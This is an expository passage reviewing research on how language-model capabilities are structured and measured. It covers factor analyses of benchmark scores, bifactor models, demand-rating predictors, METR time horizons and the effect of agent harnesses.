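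*Principal component analysis* uses all the correlations at once. The analyst rescales each column so that its variance (a measure of spread) is 1, so K tests have a total variance of K. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Its variance is the first *eigenvalue*, and dividing that by K gives the component's share of the total variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A test's *loading* on a component is the correlation between the two.

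In an invented example, three tests cover fixing bugs, writing software tests and translating poetry. The two programming tests correlate at 0.9, and each correlates with poetry at 0.3. One component is the difference between the two programming scores, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.9 = 0.10. The other two eigenvalues, 2.07 and 0.83, are the solutions of λ² − 2.9λ + 1.72 = 0. The table compares this case with one in which all three correlations are 0.8.

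| | Correlations 0.9, 0.3, 0.3: first component | Correlations 0.9, 0.3, 0.3: second component | All correlations 0.8: first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading of bug fixing | 0.95 | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| Loading of test writing | 0.95 | −0.24 | 0.93 |
| Loading of poetry | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Eigenvalue | 2.07 | 0.83 | 2.60 |
| Share of variance | 69% | 28% | 87% |

The component's 69 per cent share of the variance is not good evidence for one general ability. P between bug fixing and poetry is only 0.3² = 0.09, so a model's score on one is almost useless for predicting its score on the other. The share is high partly because two of the three tests are near-duplicates, and partly because the largest component would carry 33 per cent even if the three tests were completely unrelated.

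Analysts therefore need a rule for how many components to keep. The Kaiser criterion keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1. *Parallel analysis* shuffles each column, so that any remaining correlation is due to chance, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue exceeds nearly all those from shuffled tables. With a large sample, both rules would keep one component in the first example and discard the one that mostly represents poetry. Neither rule can distinguish a capability that only one test measures from noise.

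*Factor analysis* separates what tests share from what is unique to each. It models each score as a sum of hidden factors, each multiplied by a loading, plus a part specific to that test. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer it to principal components because a single erratic test can't dominate the result. In the poetry example, one factor with loadings of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.32 reproduces all three correlations. It accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in each programming test and 10 per cent in poetry. The rest of the variance in poetry could be a separate ability, a quirk of the answer format or luck, and nobody could tell which without a second poetry test.

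When an analysis has two or more factors, different sets of factors can reproduce the same correlations equally well. Analysts therefore "rotate" the solution, usually to one in which each test loads heavily on only a few factors, and then name each factor after the tests that load on it most. The data constrain these names only loosely. *Demand profiles*, by contrast, start from ratings of what each test item requires.

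### One factor, three or eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting ordinary text) and reasoning. Together these explained 82 per cent of the variance. But with barely more models than tasks, the fit was poor. RMSEA, a common measure of misfit that should be below about 0.08, was 0.26. Some groupings were also surprising. For example, a test of social bias was grouped with mathematics problems under the reasoning factor.

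The best evidence that these factors are distinct is that they relate differently to training. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). But comprehension and reasoning correlated with each other at 0.51, and all three factors correlated with model size, which is compatible with a more general factor behind them.

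Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They expected 12 tests to divide into four abilities familiar from research on human intelligence: reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. That statistical model failed, producing negative variances, which are impossible. They eventually accepted a model with one general factor, which accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined.

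The 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Ilić and Gignac suggest that the models' figure is higher partly because they took longer and more reliable tests, and partly because the tests were less varied than a full human battery. The second reason seems important, because nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and the three measures of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99. Near-duplicates raise the general factor's share, as the two programming tests did in the invented example.

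More recent data suggest the same conclusion. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained a single factor, which explained 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

Haznitrama and colleagues also tested models on Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing piece. When they presented the grids as images, models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, but correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of abstract visual puzzles. The second figure is based on only six models, but it is what one would expect if the standard benchmarks had left out an ability that the two puzzle tests share. A factor that is general across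 one set of tests may therefore not extend to tests outside that set.

Maimon and colleagues used a broader set of tests and found eight factors. They ran 60 models on 44 tasks, including summarising, answering legal questions and making social judgements, and gave the factors names such as "long-document comprehension" and "social and ethical judgment". Tasks of the same type often loaded on different factors, as did two question-answering tests, one based on graduate-level science and the other on trivia with supporting documents. Mathematics loaded on the same factor as a summarisation test, which Maimon and colleagues attribute to a shared need for exactness.

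Maimon and colleagues' stopping rule required the factors to explain 85 per cent of the variance, which also made a higher count more likely. Under that rule, Haznitrama and colleagues would have needed more than their single factor, which explained 75 per cent. Maimon and colleagues say that eight is a compromise between statistical support, robustness and ease of interpretation, not the one correct number.

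### Did reasoning models weaken the general factor?

If the count depends on which models are sampled, it could also change as developers build models differently. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped the models by period. On four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, harder mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. This share fell to 80 per cent among seven models from the next six months, and to 64 per cent among models released after that, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

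The last figure comes from only four models. Scores from four models can have at most three components with any variance, however many benchmarks there are, so large shares and large swings are almost guaranteed. Krakauer couldn't run parallel analysis on this period, and describes the apparent second factor as suggestive. In every analysis where he could run it, only one factor was retained.

A smaller decline has better support. With graduate-level science added as a fifth benchmark, the first component's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent between the two earlier periods, each with seven models. Krakauer believes this shows that developers' approaches are diverging, because the models were released too close together for a general trend over time to affect the correlations much. That may be right, but seven models is very few. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 per cent, and correlations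 tend to weaken as models bunch near the top of a test.

Krakauer also looked for smaller groups of abilities by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Harder mathematics and graduate science then correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53, while correlations between the two pairs were mostly negative. He takes this as a sign that models trade one kind of skill for another.

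However, much of the negative correlation comes from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal loadings, so removing the first component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's five remainders must then add up to about zero. If the remainders have equal variances across benchmarks, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, even if improving one skill never weakens another. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairs are still interesting, because the arithmetic lowers the correlations overall, but the negative correlations are very weak evidence of a trade-off.

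### A general factor and specific factors together

"One" and "many" can both be right if each score depends on a general ability and on something more specific. A *bifactor model* makes this assumption explicit. It has one general factor that affects every question and a separate factor for each benchmark, and it treats all of these as uncorrelated with one another. For a question in benchmark *k*, the version used by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, is

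probability of a correct answer = σ(*a*·*g* + *c*·*s*ₖ − *b*)

Here *g* is the model's general ability, *s*ₖ is its specific ability on benchmark *k*, and *b* is the question's difficulty. The numbers *a* and *c* are the weights of the two abilities for that question. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

Two models can get the same score on one benchmark for different reasons, and so get different scores on another. Suppose *a* = *c* = 1 and *b* = 0 on both benchmarks. On the first, a model with *g* = 1 and *s*ₖ = 0 has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly, and so does a model with *g* = 0 and *s*ₖ = 1. On the second, where both models have a specific ability of 0, the model with *g* = 1 still has a 73 per cent chance, but the other has a 50 per cent chance.

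Hardy and colleagues compared this structure with five others on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The leaderboard covers six benchmarks: broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), hard mathematics problems, varied difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), multi-step reasoning (MuSR) and following precise instructions (IFEval). They repeatedly drew small sets of questions, fitted all six structures, and tested how well each one predicted held-back answers. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a structure ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

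| Structure | What it assumes | Misfit to the correlations (RMSEA) | Prediction of held-out answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | One ability for everything | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability that affects answers only through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six abilities, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
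| Bifactor | A general ability and six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | A general ability and six specific ones, free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which fits well and predicts accurately. The two structures with freely correlated factors fit the correlations at least as well but predicted much worse, a typical sign of overfitting.

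Held-out answers are less useful for choosing between one ability and many. A structure with six unrelated abilities predicted them as well as the bifactor model did, to two decimal places. This is probably because the best guide to a model's next answer on a mathematics benchmark is its other answers on that benchmark, and a structure can use those without connecting mathematics to anything else. The independent structure fails to reproduce the correlations between benchmarks, because it assumes they are zero. A single ability reached 0.90, so one number per model predicts individual answers well, and adding specific abilities improves the predictions modestly.

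The specific factors also differ in reliability, which runs from 0, where a score is all noise, to 1, where it has none. In the bifactor model, the general factor had a typical reliability of 0.85 on held-out data. The factors specific to instruction following and mathematics had 0.68 and 0.62, and the other four had between 0.25 and 0.29. These estimates come from small samples of questions, and longer tests would raise them. Even so, this leaderboard seems to measure one general ability and something extra for each of instruction following and mathematics, with only faint signs of the other four factors.

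There is further evidence that instruction following is a separate capability. Models that used a chat template, a sign of training on instructions, scored much higher on its specific factor, which had almost no relationship with model size. The same models scored lower on the specific factor for soft reasoning, though that result was less consistent. Hardy and colleagues warn against treating either pattern as causal.

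To check the benchmark labels, they also shuffled questions between benchmarks, so that a "mathematics" group might contain science and instruction-following questions, and fitted the structures again. The flexible structures still fitted well, so good fit doesn't establish that the six benchmarks are the right six groups. In data from people, bifactor models also tend to exaggerate the general factor by absorbing similarities between questions that have other causes. Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether this happens with language models.

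### From factors to capabilities

Factor analysis was designed for people, who are separate individuals, but many models on a public leaderboard are adjusted copies or mixtures of a few originals. If a hundred developers fine-tune the same base model, the leaderboard gains a hundred rows that mostly repeat that model's strengths and weaknesses. The results of the analysis then look more certain than they are, and the most popular family of models has too much influence on them.

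Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by removing models with similar scores and then models with similar names. Their results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which is reassuring, although models with very different names can still have the same parent model. Hardy and colleagues instead directly estimated the effect of where a model came from. A model's contributor accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in scores, its architecture for 4 per cent, and its type of training and deployment for 2 per cent. After they allowed for contributor and type of training, the general factor still rose consistently with model size.

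A more serious problem is that newer models, like larger ones, are better at almost everything, which can make unrelated skills correlate. Krakauer tested this by fitting a straight-line trend over time to each benchmark's scores and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. Across 19 models, the first component's share dropped from 90 to 77 per cent, but all the correlations stayed positive. So release date explains some of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

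*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in test scores is mostly a proxy for model size. It instead proposes a structure in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. On leaderboard data, this structure removes the dominant factor and fits better than an ordinary factor model on measures that penalise complexity. The resulting capability estimates also predict scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from size.

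Whether that counts against a general ability depends on what size does. If a larger network is better at one thing that every task needs, size is the *cause* of the general ability, and controlling for it hides the very thing the analyst was looking for. If size improves many unrelated skills side by side, there may be no such ability. The correlations are the same in both cases. Size also can't be the whole story, at least when measured by the number of parameters. In Ilić and Gignac's sample it correlated with the general factor at 0.54, which leaves about 70 per cent of the variance unexplained by a straight-line relationship. (Parameter counts do leave out how much text a model was trained on.)

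These methods don't produce a general factor from every dataset. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent and three 77 per cent. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so two of the main refusal tests correlated at about −0.7 with a test that rewards answering harmless requests. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated.

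These benchmarks mostly measure how models tend to behave rather than what they are able to do, so they don't show that capabilities are separate. They do show that scores don't all rise together as models get newer and larger. The third factor is doubtful because the two benchmarks that define it, one on harmful requests and one on health, are also the only two of the eight scored by searching the answers for set phrases. They may group together because of this scoring method, much as Desai and colleagues found that a shared answer format makes capability benchmarks agree. One version of parallel analysis also kept only two factors.

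The most fundamental objection dates from 1916, when the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear when no general ability exists. Suppose that performance depends on 100 small, unrelated skills, and that each test uses 80 of them, chosen at random. A model's score is the sum of its levels on those 80. Two such tests will share 64 skills on average, so they will correlate at about 64 ÷ 80 = 0.8. Three such tests give the last column of the earlier table, where the first component accounts for 87 per cent of the variance. More generally, tests that use fractions *p* and *q* of the skills correlate at about √(*pq*). A single factor with loadings √*p* and √*q* would produce exactly that correlation, so researchers cannot tell from correlations alone whether scores reflect one general ability or many unrelated skills.

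Thomson's argument fits language models well. Nearly all of them learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain a vast number of facts and procedures, and an ordinary benchmark question needs many of these at once. Krakauer answers that a real shared mechanism is also possible, since most models have the same basic architecture and training objective. To decide between the two explanations, he tests whether the groups left after removing the general factor stay the same over time, with mixed results. On four benchmarks, four of the six remaining correlations kept their sign from one period to the next. But all four were negative, and removing the first component makes most of the correlations negative anyway.

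Who is right matters a great deal to someone who wants to change a model, but not to someone who only wants to predict scores. In Thomson's version, about 16 of the 80 skills behind one test are not used in another, even though the two tests correlate at 0.8 across models. Training that improved all 80 skills equally would raise the second test's score by about 0.8 points for every point gained on the first. Training that improved only those 16 would not change the second test's score.

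## Do a task's demands predict success better than its subject label?

We can't tell from correlations between test scores which skills two tests share, but we might be able to tell by examining the questions. A question about drug doses could require medical knowledge, arithmetic and careful reading. If we know how much of each the question requires and how much of each a model has, we should be able to predict whether the model will answer correctly, even if nobody has tested it on medicine. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built a predictor based on this idea in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* and tested it on 15 language models.

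### From ratings to abilities

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rating scales, each running from 0 (not needed at all) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. The remaining two, "atypicality" and "volume", cover things that can make a question harder without calling for a different ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the model is to have seen a similar question before. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy sums marked as one question have a high volume but need no more arithmetic skill than one easy sum. A separate score, "unguessability", is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

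Each scale describes every level in words and gives three example questions per level, so a language model can do the rating. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Five people rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The rated collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

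To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. They work out the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and define the model's ability as the level at which the curve falls to 50 per cent. For Llama-3.1-405B the ability was 4.3, based on 3,785 questions, of which the model answered 62 per cent correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. Unlike the results of factor analysis, the ability also doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

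Zhou and colleagues give an example with four scales, in which a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a question has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model exceeds the demands on every scale except the second, where the question needs 4 and the model has 2, so they predict failure. Raising the model's second ability to 4 would meet that demand, while raising its third from 4 to 5 would make almost no difference.

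Turning this into a probability requires a rule for combining the four comparisons. In the supplement to the journal version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try a simple one. They subtract each demand from the matching ability and apply σ, as in the bifactor model:

σ(1 − 0) = 0.73, σ(2 − 4) = 0.12, σ(4 − 1) = 0.95, σ(2 − 0) = 0.88

If the model had to meet all four demands independently, its chance of success would be the product, 0.07. The ordinary average, 0.67, would predict success because three adequate abilities offset the inadequate one. The geometric mean, one of the averages in the supplement, gives 0.52. None of these is very satisfactory. The first term, for example, penalizes the model for an ability the question doesn't need. The main predictor therefore learns the rule from data. It is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, fitted separately for each model.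 It takes the 18 ratings and the unguessability score and outputs a probability of success.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues score predictors by AUROC, the same measure as Hardy and colleagues' AUC. Suppose a predictor gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three questions that the model then answers correctly, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it gets wrong. The right answer has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Only the order matters, so halving every probability would leave the score unchanged. A predictor that gives every question the model's average score gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

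The ratings were compared with two other ways of predicting success. One was a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) from the question's text. The other was a small Llama model, fine-tuned to read a question and predict whether the model under test would get it right. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

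| Where the test questions come from | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the predictor has seen | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks withheld from the predictor | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks withheld from the predictor | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success no better than the fine-tuned Llama. Once the questions have been rated, though, fitting the forest takes four seconds on a laptop chip, while fine-tuning takes 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings are more accurate when the questions are unfamiliar. On withheld benchmarks, the word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing, presumably because words that go with hard questions in one benchmark go with easy ones in another. The success rates predicted from the ratings were also more realistic on these benchmarks, off by about 4 percentage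 points on average, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two methods.

GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models. It had also rated the questions, which could have biased this result, but it was still the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 rated them instead, and the overall results hardly changed.

### Ratings against labels

None of this compares demands with labels, but the supplement comes closer. Zhou and colleagues also gave the random forest much cruder descriptions of each question. These were its task type (such as summarising, giving technical help or retrieving information), its level in Bloom's taxonomy (a scheme from education that runs from recalling facts to evaluating arguments), and GPT-4o's rating of its difficulty from 1 to 5.

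| Description of the question | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks | Withheld benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| Bloom level | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Task type and difficulty | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| All demand ratings | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |

(The supplement seems to swap the captions for the two withheld settings. The columns here follow the ADeLe scores that each caption quotes for comparison.)

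Task type is a very poor predictor on new benchmarks. Types of task aren't subjects, so this is only indirect evidence about labels such as "biology" or "law". But subject labels have the same weakness, because they give no information about difficulty. Biology, for example, includes both school quizzes and open research problems. ADeLe's five knowledge scales are in effect subject labels with a level attached. Only one of them, formal science (mathematics, logic and computing), is among the six most useful inputs. The other five inputs are unguessability, abstraction, logical reasoning, spotting relevant information, and knowing what one does and doesn't know. With only those six inputs, the predictor scores 0.742 on withheld benchmarks, almost as much as with all 19.

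On familiar tasks, Zhou and colleagues' full set of ratings has a large lead over the cruder descriptions, as they claim. On withheld benchmarks, however, the full set scores 0.747 and the single difficulty rating scores 0.699, so most of what the ratings can predict about a new benchmark comes from how hard each question is overall.

For the six reasoning models in the sample, the full set averages about 0.70 on withheld benchmarks and the single difficulty rating about 0.69. The single rating is slightly better for two of the six. The gap is larger for GPT-4o, where the full set scores 0.83 and the single rating 0.73.

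Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions. OpenAI's o1 answered 84 per cent of the battery correctly, which leaves few failures to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a small reasoning model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers got only 56 per cent right, yet predictions of its success on withheld benchmarks had the lowest AUROC of all, 0.68. Perhaps the scales leave out something that determines when long reasoning succeeds.

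### What benchmarks and models look like on these scales

The ratings also help check whether a benchmark tests what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues look for specificity, meaning that the questions demand little besides the named ability, and sensitivity, meaning that they cover a wide range of levels of that ability. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning demanded a good deal of almost everything except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning section of LiveBench, which its designers meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning, also lacked specificity. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time lacked sensitivity because their questions covered too narrow a range of difficulty to separate good models from better ones.

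This may help explain why Desai and colleagues found so little agreement between "reasoning" benchmarks. If two such benchmarks also demand different amounts of knowledge, they can easily rank the same models differently.

Profiles of the models give some evidence that knowledge and reasoning are separate. Larger models had more knowledge, and small distilled models had less. Reasoning models were better at logic and mathematics, but also at picking out relevant information and working out what other people think. These last two gains appeared even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, though the result on working out what other people think rests on only about 300 questions. A developer can therefore raise some of these abilities a lot while others stay low, which would not happen if a single general ability determined them all.

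The scales are a human choice. Zhou and colleagues adapted them from research on people, animals and AI, and wanted people to be able to understand them. Most pairs of ratings in the battery are only weakly or moderately correlated, so the scales describe different properties of questions. This doesn't show that a network uses a different mechanism to meet each demand, because two demands can vary independently from question to question even if a model meets both with the same skill.

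The battery is also narrow. Its tasks are all text, most are questions with a checkable answer, and few require a model to act, see what happens and adjust. The newest of the 15 models date from around the start of 2025, and current models are much stronger. Later papers mostly use the ratings for other purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to choose small subsets of benchmarks that are cheaper to run, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the battery in studying what models tend to do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties the levels to the share of the world's population that would succeed at each question. None of these papers repeats the prediction test on current models or on agents, so the AUROC figures are best read as results about question answering in early 2025.

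### Rating a task by how long it takes a person

METR's "time horizon" is a much simpler scale, and METR designed it for agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A curve then relates a model's success to task length:

probability of success = σ(β · (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

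Here *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer and averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon should then succeed at 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 23 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

This is calculated in the same way as an ability in ADeLe, by finding where the success curve crosses 50 per cent, but with one scale instead of 18. That scale is close to "volume", which Zhou and colleagues define by the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for the task and don't count as an ability.

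Task length leaves a lot of GPT-5's performance unexplained. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If only length mattered, its chance of success on each of these tasks would be close to 50 per cent. With six attempts per task, METR's current practice, it would succeed every time at only about one task in 64. Other properties of the tasks must affect which ones GPT-5 can do, and a profile of demands is one way to look for them.

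The horizon also differs widely between domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated it from nine existing benchmarks. In July 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system was doubling much more slowly, around every 20 months. At that rate a horizon grows by about half in a year, compared with eightfold for one that doubles every four months.

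So task length predicts success only if the domain is also known. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 100-minute horizon in software would have an 88 per cent chance of completing a ten-minute software task. If its horizon for operating a computer were two minutes, 50 times shorter, its chance of completing a ten-minute task there would be 20 per cent.

In some domains, a task's length hardly helps predict success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67 per cent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those results, METR calculated that the model's success rate would drop below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes, which isn't a meaningful measure. A longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps, since the question may still depend on a few moments.

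Even within software, the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely rose as human time increased from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

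Software horizons have grown much longer since METR compared domains. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had too few sufficiently hard tasks, and METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November METR published an update that used longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information and puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon in the new results at about a working week, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

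The update also tested judgement, and the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation and programming a training run both belong to AI research, so a subject label would group them together. Models may do better at the programming because a program can check whether code works, which makes it much easier to improve their coding through reinforcement learning.

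### Predicting from how a model works

Ratings and time horizons are based only on whether a model succeeded, not on how it did so. When models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to distinguish such models by reading transcripts, the full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

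The researchers split benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity into easy tasks, which the best models of the previous six months could all solve, and harder tasks, which at least one of them failed. A language model judge compares two correct solutions to the same easy task and predicts which came from the more capable model. The researchers test the judge on older models of known ability to measure how strongly its preferences track real differences. They then use its verdicts on a new model to estimate that model's ability on the harder tasks.

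For example, if the log-odds of winning a comparison rise by 1 for each unit of ability, and the judge prefers the new model to an older one in 15 of 20 comparisons, the new model's estimated ability is ln(16/6) = 0.98 units above the older model's. The method adds 1 to both the wins and the losses to avoid infinite values. Across 16 new models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one.

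The researchers also used transcripts from one domain to predict ability in another. These are the squared errors for coding and cybersecurity:

| Source of the transcripts | Error in predicting coding | Error in predicting cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The same domain | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| The other of these two domains | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Science | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| No transcripts (average older model) | 2.14 | 1.39 |

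Transcripts of coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in mathematics and science with errors between 0.08 and 0.31. This was about as good as using transcripts from mathematics and science themselves, which gave errors of 0.42 for mathematics and 0.21 for science. Transcripts of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, therefore predicted all four abilities well. Transcripts of mathematics and science did not predict ability in coding or cybersecurity significantly better than no transcripts.

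Verdicts on easy mathematics or science solutions are probably weaker predictors than verdicts on coding transcripts because those solutions reveal so little. In one physics example, the two correct solutions were only 722 and 2,141 characters long. The judge preferred the longer one because it included a proof, and didn't notice that the answer contained a mistake. An agent that fixes a bug leaves a much longer record of plans, commands and recoveries from errors. This explanation fits better than the idea that agentic work contains mathematical ability but not the reverse. The same verdicts on coding transcripts predict both coding and mathematics, so the two abilities must rise together across these models, and a correlation is equally strong in both directions.

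The method has been tested on 16 models, nearly all of the same kind, which is not a very hard test. It failed when the researchers applied it to the first wave of reasoning models, from early 2025, with older models as judges. It underestimated their mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units, and the average squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same months. When the reasoning was hidden from the judge, the error was still 3.37.

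## Is skill with one tool or set-up the same capability as skill with another?

METR found far shorter time horizons for operating a computer through its screen than for software tasks, but both the tasks and the tools differed. A model that can write a program to rename a thousand files may fail to rename ten by clicking on icons. Whether these are one capability or two depends on how much of the skill carries over from one tool to the other.

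### From text to action

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to do anything else. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands that one program offers to others. A music service's API might include a command that takes a search phrase and returns a list of songs. In a tool call, the model writes the name of such a command and its input values in an agreed format. The scaffold reads this text, runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next call, and this repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches its step limit.

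The scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, also determines what instructions the model gets, how much of a long result it sees and what happens after an error. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that a benchmark score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. It cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code.

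### Where does the model end?

The narrowest boundary around the system includes only the core function, the network that scores possible next tokens. A slightly wider boundary adds the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, and the sampling procedure, which picks the next one. A still wider one could include the tools, the developer's standing instructions and any filters that block requests or answers. The widest boundary also includes the user.

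Harding and Sharadin draw the model's boundary at its core function, mainly because researchers already vary everything else when they test a model. Even the tokenizer can change, although it stays the same throughout training. They cite an experiment in which a different way of splitting the input improved models' scores on abstract puzzles. As a general rule, they count whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of it. They would treat very elaborate scaffolding, such as a complex chain of model calls, as creating a new model. They also separate what a model can do from what people can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware by itself.

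The case for assessing the whole system is that the system, not the core function, sends emails and runs commands. Anyone who buys an agent, or is attacked by one, deals with the whole system. Systems are also easier to rank reliably. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank what they test, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models alone.

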